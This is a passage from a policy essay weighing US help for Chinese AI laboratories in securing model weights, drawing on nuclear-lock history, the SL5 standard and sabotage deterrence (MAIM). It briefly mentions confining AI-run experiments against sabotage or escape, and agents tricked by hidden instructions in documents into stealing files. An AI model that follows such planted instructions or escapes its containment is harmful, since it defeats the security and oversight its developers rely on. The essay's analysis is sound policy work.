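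In Ding's account, earlier joint work makes that closeness tolerable. Engineers who have dealt with each other before know roughly where the other side's secrets begin. They also have practice in working around them, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they filtered the signal from a cable beside a nuclear test. Officials with no such history to go on tend to assume that sensitive information will leak, and they refuse. Ding therefore expects a state to share a simple safeguard with a rival whenever it has an interest in doing so, but to share a complex one only if the two countries' specialists have already cooperated. His four cases fit:

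| Case | Safeguard | Earlier technical work with Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Principle of the coded lock (simple) | Little, and little needed | Shared |
| Russia, 1990s | Systems for securing warheads (complex) | Substantial, from 1988 | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Coded locks (complex) | Little | Withheld |
| Pakistan, from 1998 | Coded locks (complex) | Little | Withheld |

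A simpler explanation, which leaves out the engineers, is that a government weighs the accidents and thefts its help might prevent against the harm a stronger rival might do, and helps when the accidents and thefts look worse. Both explanations account for the help to Moscow, where the danger was enormous and the likely harm from helping was fairly small, so we can only distinguish them by looking at refusals. Pakistan is the better test. After September 2001 American officials feared for its arsenal, its government was an ally and its weapons were meant for India, yet Washington still withheld the locks. In its 2025 commentary on engaging China, RAND agreed with Ding, arguing that a lack of earlier engagement held back cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

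That judgement leaves out some of the drawbacks. A government weighing benefits against drawbacks would also count the diplomatic harm of stretching the Nonproliferation Treaty and the fear of disclosing weapon secrets. Ding's theory works best as an explanation of why that fear is strong with one rival and weak with another. Read that way, the two explanations are more complementary than competing.

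Four cases cannot settle much. The two countries that had little earlier contact with American weapons scientists also had the worst legal or political complications, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of contact from the effect of those complications. Washington and Moscow approved the 1988 experiment because they already wanted arms control, and the same political will may also explain the later help. Pakistan's generals did not want an American lock, so a theory about the giver's decision cannot fully explain the outcome. None of the four cases had a complex safeguard, a history of joint work and a rival at full strength all at once, which is roughly the combination an offer to Chinese developers would need.

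AI researchers have a longer history of joint work than weapons scientists did. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's Beijing research lab introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning.

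Writing papers together is the wrong sort of history for sharing weight-protection methods, because co-authors intend to publish what they write. The people who guard model weights often cannot discuss their work even with colleagues in the same building, and they have no equivalent of the 1988 experiment to build on. By Ding's reasoning, an American offer could cover simple measures now, but complex ones would have to wait.

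### What the giver might lose

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance frontier AI worldwide, including undesirable abilities. It may help the rival more than the leader. It may expose secrets, including some that have little to do with AI, such as weak points in national infrastructure that a joint study has to examine. And it may let a hostile partner do harm directly, for example by hiding a backdoor in something the two sides build together.

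They then apply these dangers to four areas of research and conclude that protocols (written rules and best practices) and verification methods are better suited to cooperation between rivals than model testing or shared infrastructure. For weight protection, which they discuss under protocols, they suggest joint research on cryptography for very large weight files, common specifications for secure hardware interfaces, and ways for an outsider to check a developer's security without seeing the weights, modeled on nuclear safeguards inspections. Each developer's actual measures would stay confidential. They cite as precedent the international standards for cryptographic modules, on which countries worked together while keeping their own secure implementations.

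Bucknall and colleagues judge protocols favourably on the assumption that the partners only write down what they all already know. This carries little risk of disclosure, but it also provides little help. A Chinese laboratory that already knows the contents of a standard gains a common vocabulary and perhaps some pressure to comply. If the standard contains something the laboratory did not know, the favourable judgement no longer applies. Hardware specifications also fit poorly in the protocols category because they lead towards shared equipment, and Bucknall and colleagues themselves warn that a partner could tamper with shared infrastructure.

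Helping a rival protect its weights may reveal more than the protection methods being shared. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a sequel to the 2024 work on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues asked experts how outsiders might obtain the techniques behind AI progress. The experts rated human routes, including careless remarks in conversation or at conferences, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a technique that reached a rival eight months early could, on average, save it half the cost of a training run.

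So algorithmic insights can escape through the same close, repeated contact that Ding thinks complex safeguards require. An American adviser who explains which researchers need direct access to the weights may also have to explain what those researchers do with them. Some work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and RAND notes that discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. RAND partly accepts the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will find most of these secrets themselves, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

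### A recipient whose own government is a suspected thief

American nuclear security help was meant to keep weapons from terrorists, thieves and rogue officers. The governments in Moscow and Islamabad, the recognised owners of the weapons, wanted to keep out the same people. Soviet spies did steal American bomb designs, but they could not have learned anything about those designs from a coded lock, and American officials did not expect the Russian army to study donated fences to learn how to break into American bunkers.

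Weight protection lacks this separation. The upper levels of RAND's scale describe attacks by capable states, and American developers have most reason to fear the Chinese state. An American who told a Chinese laboratory how to stop such attacks would be telling a suspected thief which defences Americans consider sufficient. The laboratory could not promise to keep the information from its government, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

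A second difficulty is that Chinese officials can probably obtain a Chinese company's weights by asking. Better security at the company would protect a powerful model from criminals, disgruntled employees and other countries' intelligence services, but it would not keep the model from the Chinese military, if that is what Americans fear. The two countries' interests therefore overlap most clearly around SL3, where much of the advice is public. They become harder to reconcile above SL3, where the attackers a Chinese company would need to keep out include the United States.

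Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. His rule helps in judging how much a measure would be weakened if a thief learned about it. The coded locks on American nuclear bombs met this standard, because a Soviet officer who knew about the locks still did not know the codes. Some weight-protection measures also meet it, and an American could safely describe those even to a Chinese intelligence officer. Others work partly because attackers do not know the details.

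### Limiting who can reach the weights

The basic measure is to limit access to the weights to very few people and programs. The most detailed public guide to doing this at the highest security level is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first draft appeared in March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, which now has about 100 technical members, including government specialists and security engineers from leading laboratories, wrote the standard. It started from a public catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, and marked what a laboratory would have to add.

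Under the draft, a developer keeps its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", small sealed parts of an already isolated network. Programs run in an enclave only after engineers have tested and digitally signed them, and nobody may write code there interactively. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, including at least one from a small group of specially vetted custodians. Researchers run most experiments outside the enclaves.

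Describing these rules adds little risk, because anyone in China can read them and an attacker who has read them still has to defeat the signatures and win over two people. Sharing the names of the custodians or the list of approved programs would be riskier, but no adviser would need to do so.

The draft cannot provide experience of working under the rules, which American laboratories are still gaining at the higher levels. Advice based on that experience would be more useful to a Chinese developer than the written rules, but it would also reveal how an American laboratory organises its research.

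The design's method for confining AI-run experiments could raise a rival's capabilities. The task force's main example of a laboratory that needs SL5 is one approaching fully automated AI research, in which models write and run the experiments. As a security measure, the draft has these experiments run in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the enclaves. A developer that knew how to do this well could hand more research to its models with less fear of sabotage or escape, so a rival might value the method more for speeding up its research than for security.

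No single rule does much by itself, and RAND stressed in 2024 that avoiding serious gaps takes a broad set of practices, all properly carried out. A coded lock was useful on a bomb even in a badly guarded bunker, but requiring signed software does little for a laboratory whose administrators can walk out with the disks. A Chinese developer that adopted only the easy parts of the American advice would still be vulnerable to a capable attacker, though it might well become safer against criminals.

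### Vetting the people inside

The task force sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, and the checks grow stricter with each level. Everyone fills in a private version of the American government's security clearance questionnaire. People in the most sensitive jobs are also interviewed, along with their referees. These staff are rechecked every 13 months, compared with every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs, and their work is monitored more closely.

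The draft leaves the detailed procedures to a separate document, and its writers list vetting among their largest uncertainties. They doubt a private company can screen staff well enough to stop the strongest intelligence services. They say laboratories may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or a new law. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view about the highest levels of protection for research secrets.

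Much of this skill is tacit. An experienced interviewer can tell which debts, grievances or foreign ties matter, and that judgment cannot be learned from a form. The methods also fail Kerckhoffs's test, at least partly, because a spy who knows what screeners look for can prepare a suitable life story. An American company that explained its screening to a Chinese one would have to assume that Chinese intelligence would study the explanation before sending its next recruit.

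The giver's own rules would also hinder sharing. From the third level up, the draft requires staff to report contacts with foreigners and restricts second jobs. From the fourth, staff must also give notice of travel, and custodians face restrictions after they leave. These rules would make it hard for the people who know most about guarding weights to spend a month with engineers in Hangzhou. The American weapons laboratories had similar rules in the 1990s, and their staff needed the government's approval to go to Russia.

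China might not need much American advice on vetting staff. The Chinese state has long experience of screening people who handle its secrets, and its agencies can look into a candidate's life far more freely than an American employer can. Better vetting does not make a model more capable, so sharing vetting methods raises little concern about capabilities, but it does raise a concern about political screening. Pakistan's version of American personnel screening included a candidate's political affiliations. A Chinese version might do the same, and could catch an engineer who wanted to warn outsiders about a dangerous model as easily as one who wanted to sell it.

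Government help with threat intelligence would be even harder to extend to a rival. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside vetting in an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists. American agencies would share classified intelligence about attackers with American laboratories. The equivalent for a Chinese laboratory would be a briefing on what the United States knows about its own hackers or China's.

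### Capping what can leave the servers

A model's weights are much larger than the answers it gives, so a developer can physically limit how fast data leaves the place where the weights are stored, which slows copying of the weights but still lets answers through. Copying out one terabyte of weights (a trillion bytes) takes about eleven and a half days at a million bytes a second, and more than three years if the developer caps the connection at 10,000 bytes a second.

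The lower cap still allows useful work. A token is about four bytes of text, so 10,000 bytes a second carries about 2,500 tokens, enough for a few hundred people reading continuously. A popular public service would need a much higher cap. A site sending out ten million tokens a second would need 40 million bytes a second, enough to transfer a terabyte in about seven hours. The measure therefore suits models a laboratory keeps for its own research better than models it sells on a large scale, unless the developer adds other ways of noticing unusual traffic.

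Of the five kinds of protection, a physical cap on data transfer speed comes nearest to the coded lock of 1961. The principle fits in a paragraph, the arithmetic is elementary, and an engineer can check the reasoning without trusting the person who offers it. The cap also meets Kerckhoffs's test, since an attacker who knows about it still can't move data any faster. An American laboratory would want to keep its own figure secret, because an attacker could use it to work out how long a theft would take, but a Chinese laboratory would have to choose its own figure anyway.

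The tacit knowledge lies in working out how to operate under the limit. In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the task force keeps each weight enclave within a single building and requires staff to use encrypted physical media to move anything that exceeds the limit. The task force acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites, because that method depends on continuously moving huge amounts of data between them. It mentions a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates by courier once a day, and it has asked outsiders for better ideas.

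A cap therefore slows a developer, if it affects capabilities at all. The burden might fall more heavily on Chinese developers, because a company that cannot buy enough of the best chips has more reason to pool its chips across several locations and would lose more by stopping. A Chinese engineer could suspect that American advice to keep everything in one building was meant to hold China back. Americans recommend the same measure to their own laboratories, so the suspicion would be wrong, but fewer people would believe the advice until those laboratories had adopted it.

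### Encrypting weights while a chip uses them

Developers can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, and anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing prevents this with special hardware. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Before the owner of the weights sends the key, the chip proves what it is and which software it is running by signing a statement with a secret that its manufacturer built in, a process called attestation.

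In *AI Security Priorities*, the specialists ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first among the areas they considered important for AI security, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and Irregular staff helped design the exercise. The paper discloses these ties, which are a reason for caution mainly about its recommendations on testing and auditing, because those are close to the company's business.

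Chip companies sell products with some of these features and publish documentation for them, but the task force found that these products still fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, part of the protection depends on a separate processor in the same machine. Commercial makers also generally do not promise that their products will resist an attacker with physical access. Designers have to include the missing features before a chip goes into production, so an AI laboratory has to persuade its suppliers years ahead. No American laboratory could hand this measure over, because chip designers hold most of the know-how and the strongest version does not exist as a product.

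China may not need American help with this. One of the two approaches that the task force calls promising is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips that doesn't require the owner to trust the separate processor. An American standard for protecting weights from hostile states thus cites work on a Chinese company's hardware as a possible way forward, so the Americans might learn something from an exchange in this field.

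Selling American hardware differs from giving advice because a chip that protects weights also trains and runs models. Secure AI chips would raise a Chinese developer's capabilities more than any advice could, and American rules restrict their export for that reason. A small module that only stored keys would avoid most of this problem. Explaining the weaknesses of existing chips would help a defender choose between them, but it would also tell an attacker what to target in American data centres that use the same chips.

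The Chinese would have to believe that whatever the Americans sent was safe, and their treatment of Nvidia in 2025 suggests that would be hard. In July the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with American export rules. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited calls in the American Congress for tracking features on exported chips. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May would have required advanced chips to include location verification.

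Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer argued in a company blog post that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches, because hackers would find and use them too. The regulator published no evidence for its suspicion, but in August Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

The regulator's accusation was plausible because American legislators were proposing that chips transmit information about themselves. Pakistani officials had feared a hidden kill switch in American nuclear locks on less evidence. Still, the regulator may not have been entirely sincere. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and questioning an American supplier during trade talks was also a way to apply pressure.

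Attestation would be awkward to offer after such a dispute. A chip that reports its identity and software to a distant party does something close to what the regulator said it feared, even though the purpose is to protect the owner. A Chinese laboratory would also have to trust the secret that the American manufacturer built into the chip, since every proof relies on it. Russian officers overcame a similar fear by reading Oracle's database code in a locked room in California, but inspecting the billions of transistors in a finished chip is much harder than reading code, which takes specialists a few weeks. Published designs that Chinese companies could manufacture themselves would be easier to accept, and the Americans would then be sharing knowledge instead of a product.

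### Isolated facilities

The last kind of protection is a secure building. At SL5 the task force wants no connection between the developer's sensitive network and the outside world, and it bases its construction rules on those for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and two authorised people must always be present. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where protected material is left in the open. Shielding in the structure and around the racks stops electronic signals from escaping.

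Most of these rules are public, and more guidance is coming. NIST's draft advice on securing AI data centres recommends layers of protection, including end-to-end encryption, strict identity controls and sometimes physical separation from other networks, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the centres that train the most advanced models separately, because they concentrate so much value and attract both capable states and sophisticated insiders.

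Walls still work when thieves know about them, so general building advice is among the safest things to share. Shielding is more sensitive, and the United States would probably withhold its classified shielding standards from a Chinese laboratory, as it did from Russia. The laboratory could manage without them, because China builds its own data centres and secure government buildings. Running a secure facility is harder than building one, because staff cannot simply download a software update or bring in a repair technician.

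American developers have little experience of SL5 security to pass on. The task force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 they will be able to adopt it within six months of deciding to. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. It argues that developers could build them with proven technology, using devices that let data pass in one direction only and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. Such a site would need limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. A laboratory that is still training and changing its models would find these conditions much harder to accept, which probably explains why the two groups differ about how much of the necessary technology already exists.

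RAND recommends the sites for national security and emergency response, which complicates offering their designs to China. A government that can run a powerful model where its enemies cannot reach it may use the model for military planning or intelligence work that it would not otherwise risk. Unlike a rule about signed software, a design for such a site could also serve as a design for a military AI centre.

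The mock warhead store in Moscow, where Russian engineers tested monitoring equipment with American support, suggests a way to work on the engineering without handing over a finished design. The AI equivalent could be a small test site holding an open-weight model, which nobody has a reason to steal. Chinese and American engineers could try out access rules, data caps and one-way connections there, and each side could adopt the measures it trusted. They would have to agree beforehand on how hard to attack the site, because an engineer who broke in by an unfamiliar method would reveal a working attack to the other side.

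## Whether a rival's weak security is a danger or an advantage

The case for helping Chinese AI developers protect their model weights assumes that theft from a Chinese laboratory would hurt Americans, much as an unauthorised Soviet launch would have. But American intelligence agencies may prefer Chinese laboratories to stay easy to break into, so that they can monitor the work there and, in an emergency, stop it. Nuclear locks did not present this choice, because a lock inside a Soviet warhead did not make the warhead harder for Americans to find or destroy.

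### What a thief could take

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released its new model GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Z.ai had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model turns real vulnerabilities into attacks, only those two outscored it among the models Z.ai tested.

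*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) cites an American and British government analysis that rated the hacking abilities of recent top Chinese models well behind those of the best American ones. But the same analysts found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assessed systems from seven Chinese developers and concluded that they can already contribute meaningfully to such operations. Chinese models may therefore attract thieves who cannot get the best American ones.

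The harm would spread beyond China. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the hackers probably did not need to steal them. Theft adds to the danger only when the stolen model can do something that openly available models cannot.

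A thief also has to be able to use the stolen model. Webster points out that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities takes expertise and computing power as well as a good model, and that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a similar argument from a senior engineer at Zhipu, which has a commercial interest in open release. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to threaten China's national security with a published model, and that the United States, which has it, already owns stronger models. But attacking a few valuable targets takes less computing power than serving millions of customers. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, so 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each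 could just about hold it. A well-funded criminal group could rent that many chips, and a hostile state could buy them.

A model may be worth guarding for a few weeks even if its developer plans to release the weights. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Someone who stole the weights during that period could have attacked those organisations before they fixed the vulnerabilities.

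### How well Chinese developers guard their models

No independent body appears to have published a rating of weight protection at a Chinese developer. The nearest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety in general. In July 2026, it gave Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud division a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. All three got the same grades for their safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe how they will test and control dangerous models. xAI, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, also failed overall. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

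These grades are weak evidence of how well companies protect their weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the seven reviewers worked mainly from public material and a survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would still get a poor grade.

A published policy would not settle the matter either. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twelve companies worldwide had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Such policies commonly include measures to protect model weights from intruders. But a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that compared AI companies' conduct with their earlier voluntary commitments and found that they had done least on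 weight security.

Chinese testers have examined AI models more than the facilities that house them. In July 2025 CAICT, a state-linked research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, so outsiders cannot tell which company has which problem.

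CNAS reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. If a laboratory lets such agents work on its own computers, an attacker could try to steal files by hiding an instruction in a document that an agent might read. Nobody has shown publicly that this has happened at a Chinese laboratory.

Industry observers told Reuters in the summer of 2026 that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and focus on making their models more capable. Laboratories with those priorities may also neglect security, although access rules and guards require little computing power. The best guess is that Chinese developers protect their weights no better than American ones, most of which Thiergart placed between SL2 and SL3 in 2025. This is only a guess, and a large company such as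 Alibaba may have much better security than a start-up.

Beijing seems to take theft seriously. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Cheung and Wang, The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The officials also raised the idea of treating leaks and theft as offences under the National Security Law. Heavier penalties may deter employees but will not deter hackers in other countries.

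### The case for leaving laboratories exposed

A Chinese laboratory with poor security is easier for American intelligence to watch. Its weights may be of little use to Washington, which has access to stronger models. Plans, test results and signs of a sudden advance would be much more useful, because they would show whether the laboratory was close to building something dangerous.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives exposed laboratories a larger role. It argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could overwhelm its rivals and perhaps neutralise their nuclear weapons. The rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would try to stop the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers, and bomb the data centre as a last resort.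 Each government would expect this and hesitate to race ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable an AI project before anyone can use the result, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

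Sabotage is a credible threat only if the saboteur can reach the target. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that rivals can reach today's projects because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, supply chains for advanced chips are fragile, and security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". They advise states against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise recommends guarding weights against terrorists but not against superpowers. It also draws on Nunn-Lugar aid to Russia, though in connection with China's AI chips.

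Critics have raised several objections to MAIM. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. David Abecassis suggested that a recursion, in which AI research is fully automated, might finish in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that fully automated research could turn a small lead into a large one, and that most projections have the recursion taking months to years. Critics at RAND objected that a government might ignore the threat of sabotage, because halting its programme would be about as bad as having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would still force such a government to spend on defences and might lead it to choose less risky methods.

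The last reply is the weakest for deterrence, since a government that spends heavily on defences may end up with a project nobody can stop. But the argument for keeping Chinese laboratories exposed does not depend on MAIM working perfectly, because an American president who feared a Chinese project would want the option of disrupting it even if the threat of disruption had failed to prevent it.

### If neither side can reach the other's projects

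Protection strong enough to keep out every foreign state would prevent milder forms of sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and leave only violent ones. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile attack, with a risk of nuclear war. A president would have to choose between bombing a data centre in China and accepting whatever AI it produced.

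According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual sabotage works only if security in the main projects is strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from acquiring the models, yet weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere. This would be roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. American help up to SL3 would therefore reduce Washington's own access to a rival's projects only a little, while help towards SL5 would remove most of it.

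States such as Russia complicate this compromise. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a country with a weak AI programme that may hope to steal its rivals' best models. Any gap that lets American spies into a Chinese laboratory may let Russian ones in too, because no security level shuts out one skilled foreign service while admitting another. Washington can help China keep out criminals and go on spying, but it can't do much to prevent theft by a third state without losing some of its own access.

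Some protections would reduce this loss. Capping how fast data can leave a building makes the weights hard to steal, but an intruder could still spoil a training run. Encrypting weights inside the chip also does more against copying than against disruption, since an attacker can still cut the power. An isolated building, however, keeps out thieves, saboteurs and observers. An American offer that favoured caps on outgoing data speed over isolation would preserve more of Washington's ability to interfere, though Chinese engineers would probably notice this.

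American laboratories are working towards SL5. If they reach it and Chinese laboratories do not, Washington could disrupt a Chinese project, but Beijing would struggle to do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic, and a race in which only the Americans had hardened would frighten Beijing most. Helping China to catch up would remove the imbalance, but then neither government could easily see or stop what the other was building. This is the best reason to pair any help above SL3 with some form of inspection, which would give each government some of the information it now gets from spies.

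### What is left to steal when developers publish

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the world should encourage open source. China's best-known models are open-weight, but several developers keep some models closed, and Alibaba has changed course more than once:

| Developer | Model | Weights in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 Max | Closed; customers use it through Alibaba's servers |
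| Alibaba | Most powerful Qwen 3.6 | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | Published |
| Alibaba | Latest Qwen flagship, as of November | Unveiled without weights |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Published 11 days after release |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Published after a period of restricted access |

Webster thinks Alibaba closed Qwen 3.6 for business reasons, because it sells cloud services and has the computers to run the model for customers itself. Smaller companies gain more from publishing their models. A Zhipu executive said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, where people will not trust its servers. Leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

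Beijing has its own reasons to favour publishing model weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five per cent of America's computing power. Open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their chips to those models. Officials, banks and the army can also run a published model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

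Xi's speech also called for security and control. Chinese legal scholars have proposed a tiered system in which companies publish ordinary models freely and the government reviews or withholds the most sensitive ones. Webster expected officials to curb open releases only when risks they could not reduce outweighed the benefits. He thought they might wait, since the leading Chinese models were about six months behind American ones, so the Americans would probably run into any new danger first.

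Two months after he wrote, the Ministry of Commerce took a step towards closing the strongest models. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, its draft of 16 October would require a licence to export the weights, source code and training methods of any model that met one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this, and the largest used about a fifth as many.
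- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did by October, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on overall performance or on a narrower measure, such as how much people use it.

The draft rules would not affect weights that are already public. Foreigners could also still use Chinese models through apps and online services, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The draft does not make clear whether uploading weights for anyone to download would count as an export. The registration form exporters must already complete asks about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk suggests that this may refer to open release. If it does, China's most capable models would increasingly stay on company servers, and thieves would have more reason to steal them.

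Developers have also begun to weaken the models they publish. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whether a company still holds a more dangerous version depends on the method. If engineers left hacking material out of the training data, no such version exists. If they trained the abilities away afterwards, the earlier copy may still be on a server, and a thief would want it much more than the public one.

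### Whether better locks would lead to riskier models

Drivers who wear seatbelts may drive a little faster, an effect economists call risk compensation. Americans who feared that trusted locks would let Soviet forces go to full alert had a similar worry. If better security halved the chance of theft from an AI developer, and the developer then felt safe enough to build a model that would do twice as much harm in a thief's hands, the expected harm from theft would not change.

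Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues have modelled the general problem, and the research group Modeling Cooperation has turned their model into an interactive tool. In the model, companies choose how capable and how safe to make a system, trading one against the other. A safety breakthrough lets them build an equally capable system at lower risk. But a company that wants to beat its rivals can use the breakthrough to build a more capable system at the old level of risk, and if its rivals do the same, the whole safety gain can disappear. The breakthrough increases total risk only under restrictive assumptions.

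The result changes when companies are already building the most capable systems they can. They cannot use extra safety to build more capable ones, so any safety gain reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most where companies care least about safety, and that small improvements may be wasted on companies that are already fairly cautious.

Chinese developers seem closer to the careless end of the model, at least about theft. A company that lets anyone download its weights is plainly not holding back for fear of theft. A shortage of chips limits it much more, and better security would not ease that shortage. By this reasoning, help with weight protection would do little to speed up DeepSeek or Moonshot. The seatbelt objection is stronger for a cautious company with spare computing power, or for a government project that has delayed a dangerous training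 run until it can secure the results.

Direct evidence is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to keep choosing it after both players had done so. This suggests that Chinese developers, who see themselves as behind, may take risks whatever help they get. But the experiment was a game, and it did not test whether better protection makes players bolder, as the objection claims.

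Written safety policies may be better evidence than games. These policies commonly list weight security among the safeguards for dangerous models, so a developer that follows its own policy may go ahead with a riskier model once its security improves. This compensation would be by design, and it might still leave the world safer, as long as the security gain was real and the developer did not overestimate it.

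### When the United States would gain

The United States would gain from better security at a Chinese laboratory when the laboratory keeps a model closed, that model can do serious harm that freely available models cannot, and someone other than the United States is likely to steal it and able to run it. If any of these conditions is missing, the benefit mostly disappears. For example, guarding a closed model that was no better than a freely available one would achieve very little.

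The latest Qwen flagship is closed and criminals might well want it, but outsiders do not know whether it is much more dangerous than the models anyone can download. The case for helping is stronger for a model such as GLM-5.3 in the weeks before its weights are published, or for an original model that a company keeps after releasing a weakened version. In these cases, help up to SL3 would protect against the most likely thieves, and American intelligence would lose little.

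A Chinese project that was close to automating AI research would meet all three conditions. Its model would be closed and dangerous, and Russia would have a strong reason to steal it. American officials would also want to be able to watch and disrupt this project more than any other, so they would be least willing to help protect it.

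## What an offer would tell the other side

Help up to SL3 would do little harm to American intelligence, which makes it easy to offer but a poor way to reveal American intentions. An offer can calm Chinese fears only if the fourth premise holds, that an America seeking dominance would be less willing to make the offer than an America mainly worried about theft. Chinese officials must also believe that the offer is what it appears to be, which is half of the fifth premise.

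### How an act can reveal intentions

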